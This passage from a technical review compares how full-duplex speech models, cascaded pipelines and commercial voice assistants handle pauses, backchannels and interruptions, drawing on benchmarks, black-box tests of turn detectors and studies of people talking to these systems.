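A system can produce backchannels without being full-duplex. In Instruct-FD, Gemini gave suitable backchannels every time the user checked for attention with a phrase like "you know?" and in 91.7% of cases where the user announced a pause. It gave none in the right places when the user talked continuously. When instructed to stay silent, it did so in only 8.3% of the announced pauses.

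A silence detector could produce this pattern. It would trigger a reply when the user paused, and the instruction would determine whether the reply was a short acknowledgement or a full answer. The user would still hear something like a backchannel, but the way Moshi inserts an "mhm" during speech wouldn't explain Gemini's behavior.

Moshi had the best backchannel timing in DuplexAct-Bench, but all the systems scored low. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match with suitable moments, Moshi scored 0.108, PersonaPlex 0.097, GPT-Realtime-2.1 0.032 and Gemini 2.5 0.003. Gemini 2.5 perhaps scored so low because these trials had fewer convenient pauses than those in Instruct-FD.

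Results differ across tests of how Moshi handles a user's backchannels, such as "mhm." It resumed its sentence in 6% of the version 1.5 clips, but kept talking in 88.3% of the Instruct-FD cases and about 73% of those in the study by Hu and colleagues. Version 1.5 is stricter because the transcript must show Moshi continuing what it was saying before. In 92% of the version 1.5 clips, Moshi's reaction fell into a category that covers both silence and irrelevant speech. It responded to the backchannel in only 2%, so the low score doesn't mean that it usually treated backchannels as requests.

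M3-DuplexBench measured how long the models kept talking after a backchannel or an interruption began. In natural conversations, Moshi continued for an average of 1.83 seconds after backchannels and 1.03 seconds after interruptions, while PersonaPlex continued for 4.07 and 2.06 seconds. Both models stopped sooner after interruptions, and the difference was larger for PersonaPlex. However, the benchmark labels any isolated stretch of speech up to 0.8 seconds long as a backchannel. A quick "wait" would therefore count as one, and a model that stopped for it would lose points.

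Commercial turn detectors also have trouble telling interruptions from backchannels and other sounds. In TurnBench, OpenAI's `server_vad` caught 99.0% of interruptions but reacted to 45.8% of the sounds it should have ignored. A simple loudness detector did about equally well. The `semantic_vad` setting reduced false alarms to 27.1% but caught only 48.4% of interruptions. TurnBench doesn't score full-duplex models on this task because its method doesn't account for the system's own speech.

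### Other overlapping speech

The older commercial systems differed widely in how they handled a user's remarks to another person and voices in the background. In version 1.5 of the benchmark, Nova Sonic resumed its sentence after 90% of the remarks to others and 98% of the background speech. Gemini 2.0 Live did so after 99% and 30%, GPT-4o Realtime after 2% and 4%, and Moshi after 19% and 7%.

GPT-4o Realtime stopped speaking 0.23 seconds after an interruption began, 0.21 seconds after a backchannel, and 0.18 seconds after either a side remark or background speech. These similar latencies suggest that its turn detector triggered the stops, because a system that first worked out what the sound meant would probably take longer in some situations than others. Moshi's average latency varied more, from 0.42 to 1.16 seconds. Users could find that both assistants stop when someone nearby speaks,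 but OpenAI's engineers could address this by changing the detector, while Kyutai's would have to retrain the model.

Without special instructions, GPT-Realtime-2.1 passed every DuplexAct-Bench trial in which it had to keep going despite harmless user input. The test differs from version 1.5, so comparing the two scores doesn't give an exact measure of OpenAI's progress, but it does show why the 2024 model's result shouldn't be taken to represent OpenAI's current products.

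Some tasks, such as simultaneous interpretation, require the system to talk while the user is still talking, which a turn-based system can't easily do. Moshi and PersonaPlex both scored zero here, although full-duplex models should have an advantage. The three commercial systems in the table also scored zero. Moshi's training included nothing like simultaneous interpretation.

### What recordings leave out

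A test that plays recorded user speech can count how often Moshi interrupts, but it can't show how an interruption affects the rest of the conversation, because the recording continues regardless. If Moshi starts talking while a real user pauses, the user might give up the turn, repeat the request or complain. A well-timed "mhm" also gets no credit for encouraging the user to go on.

Fixed recordings of the user can also make the conversation incoherent. If Moshi asks "Which day?" and the next recorded line is "No, after nine," Moshi has to respond to a user who ignored its question. To measure this effect, Fukuda and colleagues tested six models on conversations that contained either the models' own earlier replies or the original human replies. All six distinguished turn endings from pauses better with the human replies. Some of the errors found with fixed recordings may therefore result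 from incoherent conversations.

Tang and colleagues limited their scenarios to about two replies for this reason. *An LLM Is All You Need* (2026) reports that a newer test, InteractionBench, includes ten conversations of more than twenty turns. However, InteractionBench also plays the same recorded user speech to every system.

The examiner in version 2 avoids the problem by reacting, and its results suggest that scores depend a lot on the conversation partner. The difference between a fast and a slow examiner would not show up in a recording made at a single pace. On keeping track of people and things mentioned earlier, Moshi scored 2.76 out of 5 with the fast examiner and 3.84 with the slow one, while GPT-Realtime fell from 4.51 with the fast examiner to 4.12 with the slow one.

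*τ-Voice* (2026) points out that testers can't set exactly when the reactive examiner in version 2 interrupts, yields or gives a backchannel, so two systems may face different challenges. The examiner is also a commercial voice system with its own turn-taking faults, so if it and Moshi talk over each other, either could be the cause.

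## Pipelines that imitate full-duplex behaviour, and tests that separate model from software

A cascade can score almost the same as PersonaPlex on much of Full-Duplex-Bench. *DuplexCascade* (Yang, Fujita and Sudo, 2026) describes a pipeline of speech recognition, a text model and speech synthesis, none of which is a speech model like Moshi. The pipeline stops when the user interrupts, keeps talking when the user says "mhm" and gives backchannels of its own.

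| Measure | DuplexCascade, version with backchannels | PersonaPlex, public version |
|---|---|---|
| Talks during a natural pause | 45.8% | 43.1% |
| Answers a finished turn | 89.9% | 90.8% |
| Replies after an interruption | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Quality of that reply (0 to 5) | 4.01 | 4.29 |
| Delay before an ordinary reply | 0.57 s | 0.17 s |
| Delay after an interruption | 0.85 s | 0.24 s |

The clearest difference between a pipeline and a Moshi-style model is delay, but a slow network connection can add as much. Someone with only recordings could easily attribute a pipeline's behavior to a Moshi-style model.

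### DuplexCascade, one micro-turn at a time

DuplexCascade works without a VAD. It divides the conversation into micro-turns, as Thinking Machines' model does, but they last 0.6 seconds and contain text instead of sound. If it handled the traveler's call, it would work like this:

1. The recognizer transcribes the traveler's speech as it arrives, and every 0.6 seconds the software sends the new words to the text model. During the pause after "a train to Lyon on," there are no new words, so the software sends a "no voice" token.
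2. The text model answers each micro-turn with a control token. "User is speaking" keeps the assistant silent, and the model should also choose it during the pause.
3. After "with a bike," the model outputs "user finish speaking" and the first few words of its reply. It then continues a few words at a time, receiving a new micro-turn from the traveler in between.
4. When "No, after nine" arrives, the model outputs "user is interrupting" and abandons the reply. If the traveler says "mhm" instead, it outputs "user backchannel" and goes on listing trains.
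5. To give a backchannel itself, the model outputs "system backchannel," and the software plays a randomly chosen prerecorded clip.

The text model therefore picks the moment for an "mhm" but not its sound. In Moshi, one model generates both.

Yang and colleagues trained the text model, Qwen2-7B-Instruct, on 50,000 written dialogues and no audio. A program cut the dialogues into fragments and added simulated pauses, backchannels and interruptions. Training took five hours on eight GPUs. A model can evidently learn much of turn-taking from text and timing information, although this one can't tell a contented "okay" from an impatient one.

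Training with the token for giving backchannels also made the system reply faster and talk during more natural pauses. A version of the same design trained without it talked during only 22.2% of those pauses but took 1.72 seconds to reply. A change in training had a similar effect on Moshi.

### Controllers added to existing models

*Freeze-Omni* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) connects speech components to the same text model without changing the model's weights. A VAD detects when the user starts speaking and begins sending audio to the model in chunks. A small classifier on the model's last layer then predicts one of three states: the user is still talking, has finished and wants a reply, or has finished and doesn't need one. The classifier is much like a probe, except that its output controls the conversation. It can't classify a sound that the VAD misses, because that audio never reaches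 the model.

Freeze-Omni answered only 33.6% of finished turns in Full-Duplex-Bench. *InteractionBench* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that it answered 97% on time, but that a user's "ok" or "mhm" disrupted 60% of its longer answers.

*FlexDuo* (Liao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) puts the timing decisions in a separate audio model. Every 120 milliseconds, this model chooses one of seven actions that keep or change the assistant's state. The states are speaking, listening and idle, which is for sounds that need no response, such as a radio or a user's backchannel. FlexDuo also keeps these sounds out of the conversation record so that the assistant doesn't respond to them later.

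In telephone conversations from Fisher, a VAD-controlled assistant lost an average of 49% of its speaking time to backchannels and noises that wrongly stopped it. FlexDuo reduced this to 25%. Liao and colleagues list identical timing scores for FlexDuo with two different speech models, GLM-4-Voice and MiniCPM-o, as expected if FlexDuo alone determines the timing. FlexDuo can't make the assistant say "mhm" because the speech models it controls weren't trained to.

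Liu, Duan and colleagues (2025) used simpler rules in *X-Talk*. Their software pauses playback as soon as a VAD detects speech, then checks whether the sound was a real interruption. It resumes the reply if the sound lasted less than half a second, produced no usable transcript or contained only words from a list of fillers. The assistant could therefore resume speaking after a quick "wait", and a user who says "mhm" may notice a short break in the assistant's sentence.

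Liu and colleagues report that X-Talk's default setup responds to English requests in 272 to 610 milliseconds. This range excludes the VAD's half-second wait for silence, so a user would wait roughly 0.8 to 1.1 seconds. *Voice-Light* (2026), another cascade, had a median delay of 758 milliseconds over 36 replies. In a more detailed log of 13 turns, the system took a median of 502 milliseconds to decide that the turn had ended. One person held all the conversations, so these figures are only a rough guide.

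### Should timing be inside the speech model?

The best argument for a modular design is that it can improve an assistant's timing without making its answers worse. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Proactive Spoken Turns via a Generalized Style-Aware Full-Duplex Framework*, divide the assistant's task into two parts:

P(timing, speech | history) = P(timing | history) × P(speech | timing, history)

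A full-duplex model has to simultaneously learn when to speak and what to say, and Pan and colleagues argue that improving one can harm the other. They use a small controller that receives both speakers' audio to decide when to speak, and leave what to say to an existing speech model. The controller can also be attached to models that already have some full-duplex abilities, so an assistant could contain a full-duplex model and still get its timing from a separate controller.

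The equation holds for any system, so it doesn't show that one network must do worse. The evidence for a trade-off comes from tests. On VoiceBench, which measures knowledge, reasoning and instruction following through speech, DuplexCascade scored 65.8, compared with 30.6 for PersonaPlex and 29.5 for Moshi. Qwen2-7B scored 69.7 in an ordinary cascade, so learning to take turns lowered its score by only 3.9 points.

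But Moshi started from a different text model, which may explain much of its low score. Freeze-Omni is a closer comparison because it uses Qwen2-7B without changing its weights, and it still scored only 55.2. So some of the loss must come from connecting a text model to speech rather than from teaching it timing. Among six systems that He and colleagues class as full-duplex, those with better timing tended to complete more spoken tasks. Six systems are too few to settle whether good timing makes answers worse, but the result doesn't suggest that it always does.

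By contrast, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *DuplexSLA* that even a turn detector that considers meaning adds delay and has no access to the assistant's internal state. They therefore trained a single 7-billion-parameter model to listen, speak and label events such as "interrupt" and "backchannel" every 160 milliseconds.

In the DuplexSLA paper's tests, the model stopped correctly for 99.3% of interruptions and replied to finished turns after an average of 0.27 seconds. OpenAI's gpt-realtime-1.5 stopped for 77% to 79% and took 0.95 to 1.67 seconds to reply, depending on its turn detector. DuplexSLA also handled 98.3% of users' backchannels correctly, while no commercial system exceeded 40%.

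The backchannel comparison favors DuplexSLA, because the scoring could use the model's internal labels, which the commercial services don't provide. Zhang and colleagues also designed the benchmark and had trained the model on about 36,000 hours of pauses, interruptions and backchannels. The comparison is good evidence against the turn detectors in the tested products, but not against the best modular designs, because it leaves out FlexDuo and DuplexCascade.

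### Tests an outsider can run on a closed service

A system can seem patient when it is only slow to respond. In *People Making Conversation*, Bastani and Modarressi (2026) played pauses from real conversations to several systems. Grok Voice started talking during only 7% of the pauses, fewer than Moshi or PersonaPlex. In another 86%, it responded to the pause so slowly that the person had already resumed speaking.

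Researchers sometimes infer the cause from documentation. OpenAI hadn't disclosed exactly how ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode handled turns, so *Everything Counts* (2025) inferred from the company's API guide that the mode used silence to detect the end of a turn. Testers who can change settings or read event logs can get more direct evidence.

| Test | Result that points to scaffolding | Result that points to the model | Status |
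|---|---|---|---|
| Change the silence setting | Reply times change by about the same amount | Reply times stay the same | Run on OpenAI's Realtime models |
| Switch off automatic interruption | The assistant now talks over the user | The assistant still stops | Proposal |
| Play a cough, an "mhm" and a "wait" of equal loudness and length | It stops equally fast for all three | It stops only for "wait," with no outside filter in use | Partly run |
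| Compare event logs with the audio | Every stop follows a detector event, or the user hears something different from what the model produced | The model's own output stops without such an event | Run for delay on GPT-Live; otherwise a proposal |

#### The silence setting

If a timer controls the reply, the delay should follow a straight line:

reply delay = fixed delay + b × silence setting

A value of b near 1 suggests that the timer causes the delay, while a value near 0 suggests another cause. When Bastani and Modarressi raised GPT Realtime's setting from 300 to 500 milliseconds, it talked during 17% of pauses instead of 26%. The median delay rose by about 80 milliseconds, so b is about 0.4. But the median covers only replies that began before the person resumed, which leaves out the slowest ones. Testing finished sentences at settings of, for example, 300, 900 and 1,500 milliseconds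 would give a better estimate of b.

Bastani and Modarressi also tried OpenAI's semantic detector at its most patient setting. GPT Realtime then talked during only 6% of the pauses, but its first words typically came six seconds after the person had resumed. They conclude that for these hosted systems, "the endpointer is the policy," meaning that the turn detector determines the turn-taking.

Zhang and colleagues' results for gpt-realtime-1.5 support this. The model waited correctly through 71% of pauses with a 40-millisecond silence setting and 90% with the semantic detector. Its success with interruptions hardly changed. The researchers changed only the detector, so the difference in waiting isn't evidence about the model.

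Removing the detector also helps separate the model from the software. Bastani and Modarressi switched it off and explicitly requested each reply after finished turns. GPT Realtime then started replying after about half a second, an estimate of how long the model and the connection take by themselves. *TurnBench* instead scores OpenAI's detectors without the model's replies.

GPT-Live has no silence setting, so outsiders can't run this test on it.

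#### Automatic interruption

To find out what stops a turn-based assistant, a tester could switch off `interrupt_response` and any client code that stops playback, then say "No, after nine" during the list of trains. If the assistant reads the rest of the list, the software had been stopping it. If it still stops, the model must be receiving and using the traveler's speech during its reply.

#### Three sounds of equal loudness

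A plain VAD should react about equally to a cough, an "mhm" and a "wait" if they are equally loud and long. Full-Duplex-Bench v1.5 made a similar comparison using interruptions, backchannels and other speech, but not coughs. GPT-4o Realtime stopped after nearly the same delay for each.

If an assistant stops only for "wait", something must be distinguishing words or tones of voice, which could be the model or a learned filter like LiveKit's. Varying the length of the sounds would help identify simpler rules. If the assistant always resumes after sounds of 0.45 seconds but not after sounds of 0.55 seconds, it probably uses a duration threshold like X-Talk's.

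A tester could also detect recorded backchannels by looking for exact duplicates. A pipeline like DuplexCascade repeats the same few clips, so a sample of fifty "mhms" should contain some. Moshi generates each backchannel anew, so exact duplicates should be rare.

#### Logs and audio

For a Realtime API assistant, a tester could record when each `speech_started` event arrives and when the audio stops. If the assistant stops mid-sentence only when one of these events arrives, the detector is the likely cause of the stops.

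Researchers can use a log to check whether GPT-Live's users hear the model's own timing. He et al. first measured when GPT-Live's speech reached their computer. By that measure, it waited through 23 of 30 pauses and got 86% of the timing tests right, compared with 41% for Moshi. They then used the clock on OpenAI's server to remove a delay of about 1.5 seconds. By that clock, GPT-Live had spoken during 28 of the 30 pauses, and its timing score fell to 56%.

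The pauses also lasted 1.5 seconds, so a reply that began during a pause often arrived after the user had resumed. GPT-Live's apparent patience came largely from this connection delay. He and colleagues had to reconstruct part of GPT-Live's timeline, and they had instructed it to correct grammar on request, which may have made it more likely to speak. Even so, users with faster connections might find that GPT-Live interrupts their pauses more often.

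### The "Submarine" question in three kinds of system

State inertia should produce a distinct pattern of errors. Suppose an assistant is explaining antibiotics when the user says "Submarine flies in the clouds, right?" Except for the measurements on full-duplex models, the claims below are predictions based on how the systems work.

In a full-duplex model such as PersonaPlex, the word "submarine" arrives while the model is still speaking. Chang and colleagues measured a state inertia of about 0.6 seconds in PersonaPlex, long enough for the model to miss the word and answer "yes." They compare this effect to the way speaking can dampen activity in the human auditory cortex.

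With a turn-based speech model, the server cancels the reply and stores the user's audio, and the model processes the whole question only after it has stopped speaking. The model should therefore recognize "submarine" equally well whether or not it had been talking. The unfinished explanation of antibiotics stays in the conversation record and might distract it a little, but that would be a different problem from listening while speaking.

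In an ordinary cascade, a separate recognizer transcribes the user's question and passes it to the text model as a complete sentence. The recognizer can get a word wrong, especially if the assistant's own voice leaks into the microphone. But the text model doesn't have to leave a speaking state before it can process the user's words.

A turn detector would cause different errors:

- It may notice the user's voice too late. If it needs 500 milliseconds and the server keeps only the previous 300, the model receives something like "marine flies in the clouds."
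- It may end the turn during a hesitation after "submarine," so the assistant responds to that word alone.
- A filter may classify the question as a backchannel, so the assistant goes on about antibiotics.
- It may react to a cough and stop the assistant when nobody has asked anything.

Late detection could look like state inertia, because both affect the first word. A tester could separate them by sending the audio directly to the service, which removes echo, and asking each question both while the assistant is quiet and while it is talking. Late detection should clip the word in both conditions, and longer prefix padding should fix it. State inertia should appear only while the assistant is talking, and padding wouldn't help. Chang and colleagues ran the two conditions only on full-duplex models, so the comparison with turn-based systems is still a proposal.

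An ordinary interruption test isn't enough. PersonaPlex correctly handled 93% of the interruptions in InteractionBench, where the user made a new request whose first word wasn't necessarily the important one.

Some designs fall between these types. When a user speaks to Freeze-Omni, the server can send the audio to an idle copy of the model, so the copy that listens need not be the one speaking. DuplexCascade's recognizer keeps the word "submarine" as text, and its text model alternates between reading and writing. Neither system should show the state inertia found in PersonaPlex, though DuplexCascade might at first mistake a lone "submarine" for a backchannel. TML-Interaction-Small is harder to predict because one network both listens and speaks, in alternating 200-millisecond slices, and switching between the two might or might not lag.

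## Studies of people talking to these systems

Soon after Kyutai released Moshi, Arora, Lu and colleagues had 11 people talk to it and to a cascaded system for *Talking Turns* (2025). The participants could react to what each system did, which isn't possible with recorded speech.

### Eleven people and two systems

The participants were mainly the researchers and their colleagues. They could choose their own topic or one from a list that included places to eat in Manhattan and help with learning Python. Each session lasted about five minutes, and the recordings totaled just over four hours with Moshi and just over three and a half hours with the cascade.

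The cascade combined a VAD, a small speech recognizer, a 135-million-parameter text model and a speech synthesizer. Commercial cascades use far larger text models, so this one represents them poorly. The table compares both systems with people in Switchboard, a collection of telephone calls.

| Measure | People | Moshi | Cascade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaps between speakers, as a share of the conversation | 3.7% | 11.8% | 32.5% |
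| Overlap, as a share of the conversation | 6.7% | 3.1% | 0.4% |
| Backchannel words per minute | 4.0 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Lets the other person take the turn after an interruption | 63.6% | 17.4% | 59.4% |

These totals don't show whether any particular silence or overlap was a mistake. To judge single moments, the researchers trained a model on 2,000 Switchboard conversations. Every 40 milliseconds, this judge model takes in the last 30 seconds of audio and estimates what will happen next: the speaker continues, the speaker changes, someone gives a backchannel, someone interrupts, or nobody talks. When the user pauses, its verdict is

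"speak" if P(speaker changes) > P(speaker continues), otherwise "wait"

For backchannels and interruptions, the researchers chose the cutoffs that best matched what people did in real calls. A backchannel, for example, counts as suitable if the judge gives it more than a 10% chance. The next table shows how often the judge agreed with each kind of decision. The range for people covers Switchboard and other conversation collections.

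| Decision | People | Moshi | Cascade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaks when the user pauses | 80–82% | 93% | 88% |
| Lets the user continue after a pause | 62–75% | 53% | 45% |
| Gives a backchannel | 66–72% | 30% | 9% |
| Interrupts the user | 66–78% | 36% | 24% |
| Continues after its own pause | 62–75% | 33% | 41% |

The judge nearly always agreed when Moshi spoke at a pause, but would have taken the turn in almost half of the cases where Moshi let the user go on. When the researchers checked by hand, they found that Moshi sometimes stayed silent although the user was ready to yield the turn. This is the opposite of the first Full-Duplex-Bench result, in which Moshi talked during nearly every pause, but it is consistent with Kyutai's own conversations with users, where failing to answer was the more common timing fault.

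Arora and colleagues also conclude that Moshi interrupts too aggressively. That conclusion depends more on when Moshi interrupts than on how often. Moshi interrupted at 0.5% of the moments when only the user was talking, compared with 0.4% for people. But only about a third of Moshi's interruptions came where the judge predicted one, while at least two thirds of people's did.

Both systems also gave weak signals that their turns were not over. When Moshi paused in the middle of its turn, the user took over 46.5% of the time. The figure for the cascade was 24.2%, which is within the range for people.

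The judge is least useful when the user interrupts. It matched people's real decisions only 54% to 71% of the time in those cases, and participants rarely interrupted, so Moshi's low 17.4% in the first table is better evidence than the judge's verdicts. The cascade yielded more often, but sometimes did so when the user was only voicing support.

### What the shared failures imply

Moshi and the cascade both sometimes failed to speak after the user had finished, rarely gave backchannels, and did not signal clearly when they were going to keep talking. These failures can therefore occur in a full-duplex system and without an external turn detector, though the same failure can have a different cause in each system.

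When a user finishes a question, the cascade has to wait for silence, transcribe the question, write a reply and synthesize it. If the user hears nothing and starts talking again before the reply is ready, the measure counts this as letting the user continue, even though the cascade may have been about to answer. Moshi doesn't go through these steps, and it stays silent because it keeps predicting PAD. Arora and colleagues suggest raising the score of EPAD when the user pauses, which would not help the cascade.

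The cascade could not produce an "mhm" in the middle of the user's sentence. The software identifies backchannels from a list of common words and phrases, so the few it counted for the cascade were probably short replies, such as "okay", that happened to overlap with the user's speech. Moshi can produce backchannels, but its training conversations may have included few examples.

The synthesizer is the most likely cause of the weak signals in the cascade. If it ends each sentence with a final-sounding fall in pitch, the listener will think the turn is over even when more text is coming. In Moshi, one network produces both the words and the voice, so fixing the signals would require further training. Nobody has tested either explanation.

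Some of the failures the two systems shared could also come from the study itself, because the same 11 people talked to both systems and the same judge scored both. The judge was trained on calls between people, so it could misinterpret the pauses of any synthetic voice.

### What newer systems do

*Talking Turns* describes the 2024 version of Moshi and one small cascade. Its finding about backchannels no longer holds for full-duplex models in general. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Long-Session Degradation in Full-Duplex Speech Models* (2026) used GPT-Live-1 to play the user in conversations with other models. GPT-Live-1 produced 3.9 backchannels a minute, about the human rate in *Talking Turns*, and tried to interrupt 0.9 times a minute. Unlike *Talking Turns*, the newer study counts any utterance of up to a second as a backchannel, and it doesn't report whether GPT-Live-1's backchannels came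 at good moments. Newer cascades can also give backchannels, as DuplexCascade does with recorded clips.

The number of backchannels also depends on how the other person talks. Ohashi and colleagues counted 4.4 a minute from the original Moshi on recordings, compared with 0.25 in *Talking Turns*. One reason may be that people talked at length in their recordings, while the judge in *Talking Turns* found few suitable moments for a backchannel in its live conversations. People who ask an assistant short questions also give it few chances to backchannel.

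Moshi's failure to yield when interrupted has lasted longer. Reinforcement learning made it stop for more interruptions, but also for more backchannels.

### Comparing a system with what a person did

In *People Making Conversation*, Bastani and Modarressi test systems on real conversations between people, without anyone talking to the systems. They chose 176 lively conversations, took 427 pauses and 482 ends of turns from them, and drew 300 of each for the main test. At each pause or end of turn, a system takes the place of one of the two people. It receives the conversation so far and then the other person's speech in real time. A response counts as natural if it resembles what the replaced person did at that moment, and no listener rates it.

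The main test covered PersonaPlex, Moshi, Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, Grok Voice and the August 2025 version of GPT Realtime, which was tested at two silence settings. The table shows GPT Realtime at its default silence setting of 500 milliseconds.

| System | Silent throughout | Talks during the pause | Talks only after the person resumes | Delay after a finished turn | Length of reply compared with the person's |
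|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonaPlex | 22% | 34% | 38% | 1.12 s | 7.8 times |
| Moshi | 39% | 29% | 30% | 0.09 s | 3.4 times |
| GPT Realtime | 2% | 17% | 81% | 0.48 s | 3.5 times |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | 0% | 18% | 82% | 1.67 s | 3.3 times |
| Grok Voice | 0% | 7% | 86% | 0.92 s | 1.4 times |

Only the two full-duplex models regularly stayed silent. The commercial systems talked during fewer pauses, mostly because they were slow. GPT Realtime talked during 5% of pauses shorter than 0.8 seconds and 69% of those longer than 2.5 seconds, as one would expect from a timer followed by a fixed delay. PersonaPlex and Moshi talked during 20% to 28% of the shortest pauses.

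The late replies are harder to interpret because the test ends with at least three seconds of silence. A system that speaks late could be talking over the person or answering properly after the person has stopped. The second explanation seems likely for GPT Realtime with its semantic detector set to wait longest, since it typically started speaking six seconds after the pause.

The delays after finished turns should also be compared with care, because the turn-based systems received an explicit signal that the turn was over, while the full-duplex models had to work it out. Moshi's delay was 0.09 seconds, but it was often already talking when the turn ended, and in 19% of cases it said nothing. Both full-duplex models were usually still talking when the test cut them off after 30 seconds, though a real user would probably have interrupted much sooner. A fault in the test software makes their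 exact reply lengths unreliable.

One person's choice is also an imperfect standard, because another person might have acted differently. When Tang and colleagues gave people the test cases and instructions from their own benchmark, the participants stayed silent in 93% of the cases where silence was expected and interrupted in 81% of those where an interruption was expected, but gave a backchannel in only 64% of those where one was expected. So silence is a fairly safe standard for a pause, but a missing "mhm" isn't a reliable sign of error. When reviewers rechecked 20 of Bastani and Modarressi's pauses, they heard a backchannel from the listener in 7 of them. The scoring treats any word during a pause as taking the turn, so it could penalize a model for a natural "yeah."

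Other researchers ask people to rate recordings. In *DiffuPlex* (2026), online workers listened to interruptions from Full-Duplex-Bench and rated how well the assistant yielded and responded. Züfle and colleagues had listeners rate backchannels in clips of only 10 to 20 seconds. Someone listening to a recording can notice that an assistant stopped late or said "mhm" in an odd place, but only the person talking to it can report whether that made them lose their train of thought.

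### Preference tests of GPT-Live

OpenAI compared GPT-Live with Advanced Voice Mode in conversations of five to ten minutes. The comparison covered overall preference, turn-taking, interruptions, flow and naturalness. According to *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks*, raters preferred GPT-Live-1 to Advanced Voice Mode 75.7% of the time, and the smaller GPT-Live-1 mini 69.2% of the time.

OpenAI ran the test itself and compared its new product only with its own older one. The announcement calls the conversations "matched" without explaining how. It also doesn't say how many raters there were, how OpenAI chose them, or whether they knew which system they were judging.

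Even a perfectly run comparison of people's preferences between GPT-Live and Advanced Voice Mode wouldn't isolate the effect of full-duplex turn-taking, because GPT-Live also has remastered voices and help from GPT-5.5. On a test of graduate-level science, GPT-Live scored 84.2% with high reasoning effort, compared with 45.3% for Advanced Voice Mode. Someone who preferred GPT-Live may have liked its timing, its voice or its answers.

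An independent test gives GPT-Live a much smaller lead over a newer turn-based model. In the arena described in Artificial Analysis' *Speech Agent Arena Overview*, paid participants call two hidden systems with the same task, such as booking a dentist's appointment, and choose the call they preferred. The votes produce an Elo score, the kind of rating used in chess. On the usual scale, a system that leads by d points should win a share of comparisons equal to

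1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard* lists GPT-Live-1 at 984 or 1001 points, depending on the text model behind it, and GPT-Realtime-2.1 at 954 or 956. With a lead of 28 to 47 points, GPT-Live-1 should beat GPT-Realtime-2.1 about 54% to 57% of the time. OpenAI's win rate of 75.7% would correspond to a lead of almost 200 points. The older GPT-Realtime-1.5 has 1000 points, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, which Bastani and Modarressi ran with a silence detector, has 1063 or 1078.

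GPT-Live's lead over GPT-Realtime-2.1 could be partly due to chance. In an earlier snapshot of Artificial Analysis' *Speech Agent Arena Leaderboard*, most systems had 650 to 820 votes and a margin of error of nearly 30 points. GPT-Live wasn't yet listed, so its margin may differ.

OpenAI's result and the arena's can both be right. OpenAI compared against an older system and used longer conversations, whereas the arena's sample calls last two to three minutes and follow a task. A caller who reads out a member number and asks for Tuesday at 9:30 rarely pauses to think, so waiting through pauses and backchanneling have less chance to make a difference.

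People's preferences in the Speech Agent Arena reflect more than turn-taking. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing the Speech Agent Arena* (2026) reports that people generally preferred systems that responded faster, but one setting of Gemini 3.1 Flash Live that takes about three seconds to respond is nearly as popular as the one that takes one second. People also liked some calls that failed. At launch, Gemini led on preference but completed only 74.6% of its tasks, while Grok Voice completed 94.7% and was far less popular.

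Moshi and PersonaPlex have no arena score, so no live preference test places them on the same scale as GPT-Live. Scale AI's *Voice Showdown*, another preference test, still covered only turn-based conversation in March 2026.

### Reports from companies that use GPT-Live

The language-learning company Speak reported almost 80% fewer interruptions in "early evaluations," according to OpenAI's announcement of the API version. Speak was already an OpenAI customer, and its *Live Roleplays powered by OpenAI Realtime API* describes an earlier tutor built on GPT-4o.

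Language learners are a demanding test, because they often stop mid-sentence to search for a word. But the announcement doesn't name the earlier systems, give their silence settings, or define an interruption. It also leaves out how many learners took part and how long they waited for a reply after they finished speaking.

The missing settings matter because a different turn detector can have a similar effect. In Bastani and Modarressi's test, replacing a 300-millisecond silence timer with the patient semantic detector cut by 77% the share of pauses during which GPT Realtime talked, but made it very slow to respond. If GPT-Live-1 reduced interruptions by 80% and still answered promptly, that would be an advance over changing the detector, but Speak's figure covers only interruptions.

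Yelp, which uses GPT-Live-1 to answer calls to restaurants and other businesses, reports better turn-taking and "meaningful improvements in call handling rates," but gives no numbers. Its chief technology officer adds that callers now speak in fuller, more natural sentences, which would mean the new system also changed how callers behave.

### How people adapt, and why causes are hard to find

In *What Changes When the Interlocutor Is an AI?*, Scheinberg, Agrawal and colleagues had 78 university students of German look for differences between two pictures, once with a classmate and once with OpenAI's gpt-realtime. With the AI, the students took fewer, longer turns, paused less within them, responded more slowly and talked for a smaller share of the time.

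The AI treated a silence of only 200 milliseconds as the end of a turn, so it may have cut off students who hesitated. That alone could make the remaining turns look more fluent, because a long pause would have ended the turn. Or the students may have learned to keep talking. Classmates could also usually see each other, while the AI had only a written description of its picture. Scheinberg and colleagues can show that the conversations differed, but they can't tell which of these factors was responsible.

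Callers adapt to an assistant, which affects any count of interruptions in live use. Suppose a booking assistant cuts a traveler off after "a train to Lyon on." On the next call, the traveler says "Lyon, Friday, with a bike" in one breath, and the assistant doesn't interrupt. The count has gone down although neither the model nor its turn detector has changed. With a more patient assistant, callers can relax, speak in longer sentences and pause more, which gives it more opportunities to interrupt.

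The user's behavior can also affect the system. In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Long-Session Degradation in Full-Duplex Speech Models*, PersonaPlex became less responsive over long sessions, and the decline was worse when GPT-Live-1 played the user than with a simulated user who never interrupted or gave backchannels. A five-minute test with a colleague who avoids interrupting could miss this problem.

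Researchers could learn more about causes by changing one setting at a time in live conversations. They could randomly assign callers to a silence threshold of 500 or 1,200 milliseconds with the same turn-based model, or to one of two levels of PAD bias with the same Moshi weights, without telling callers which version they had. Playing the callers' recorded speech to both versions would help separate the effect of the system from the effect of people changing how they talked.
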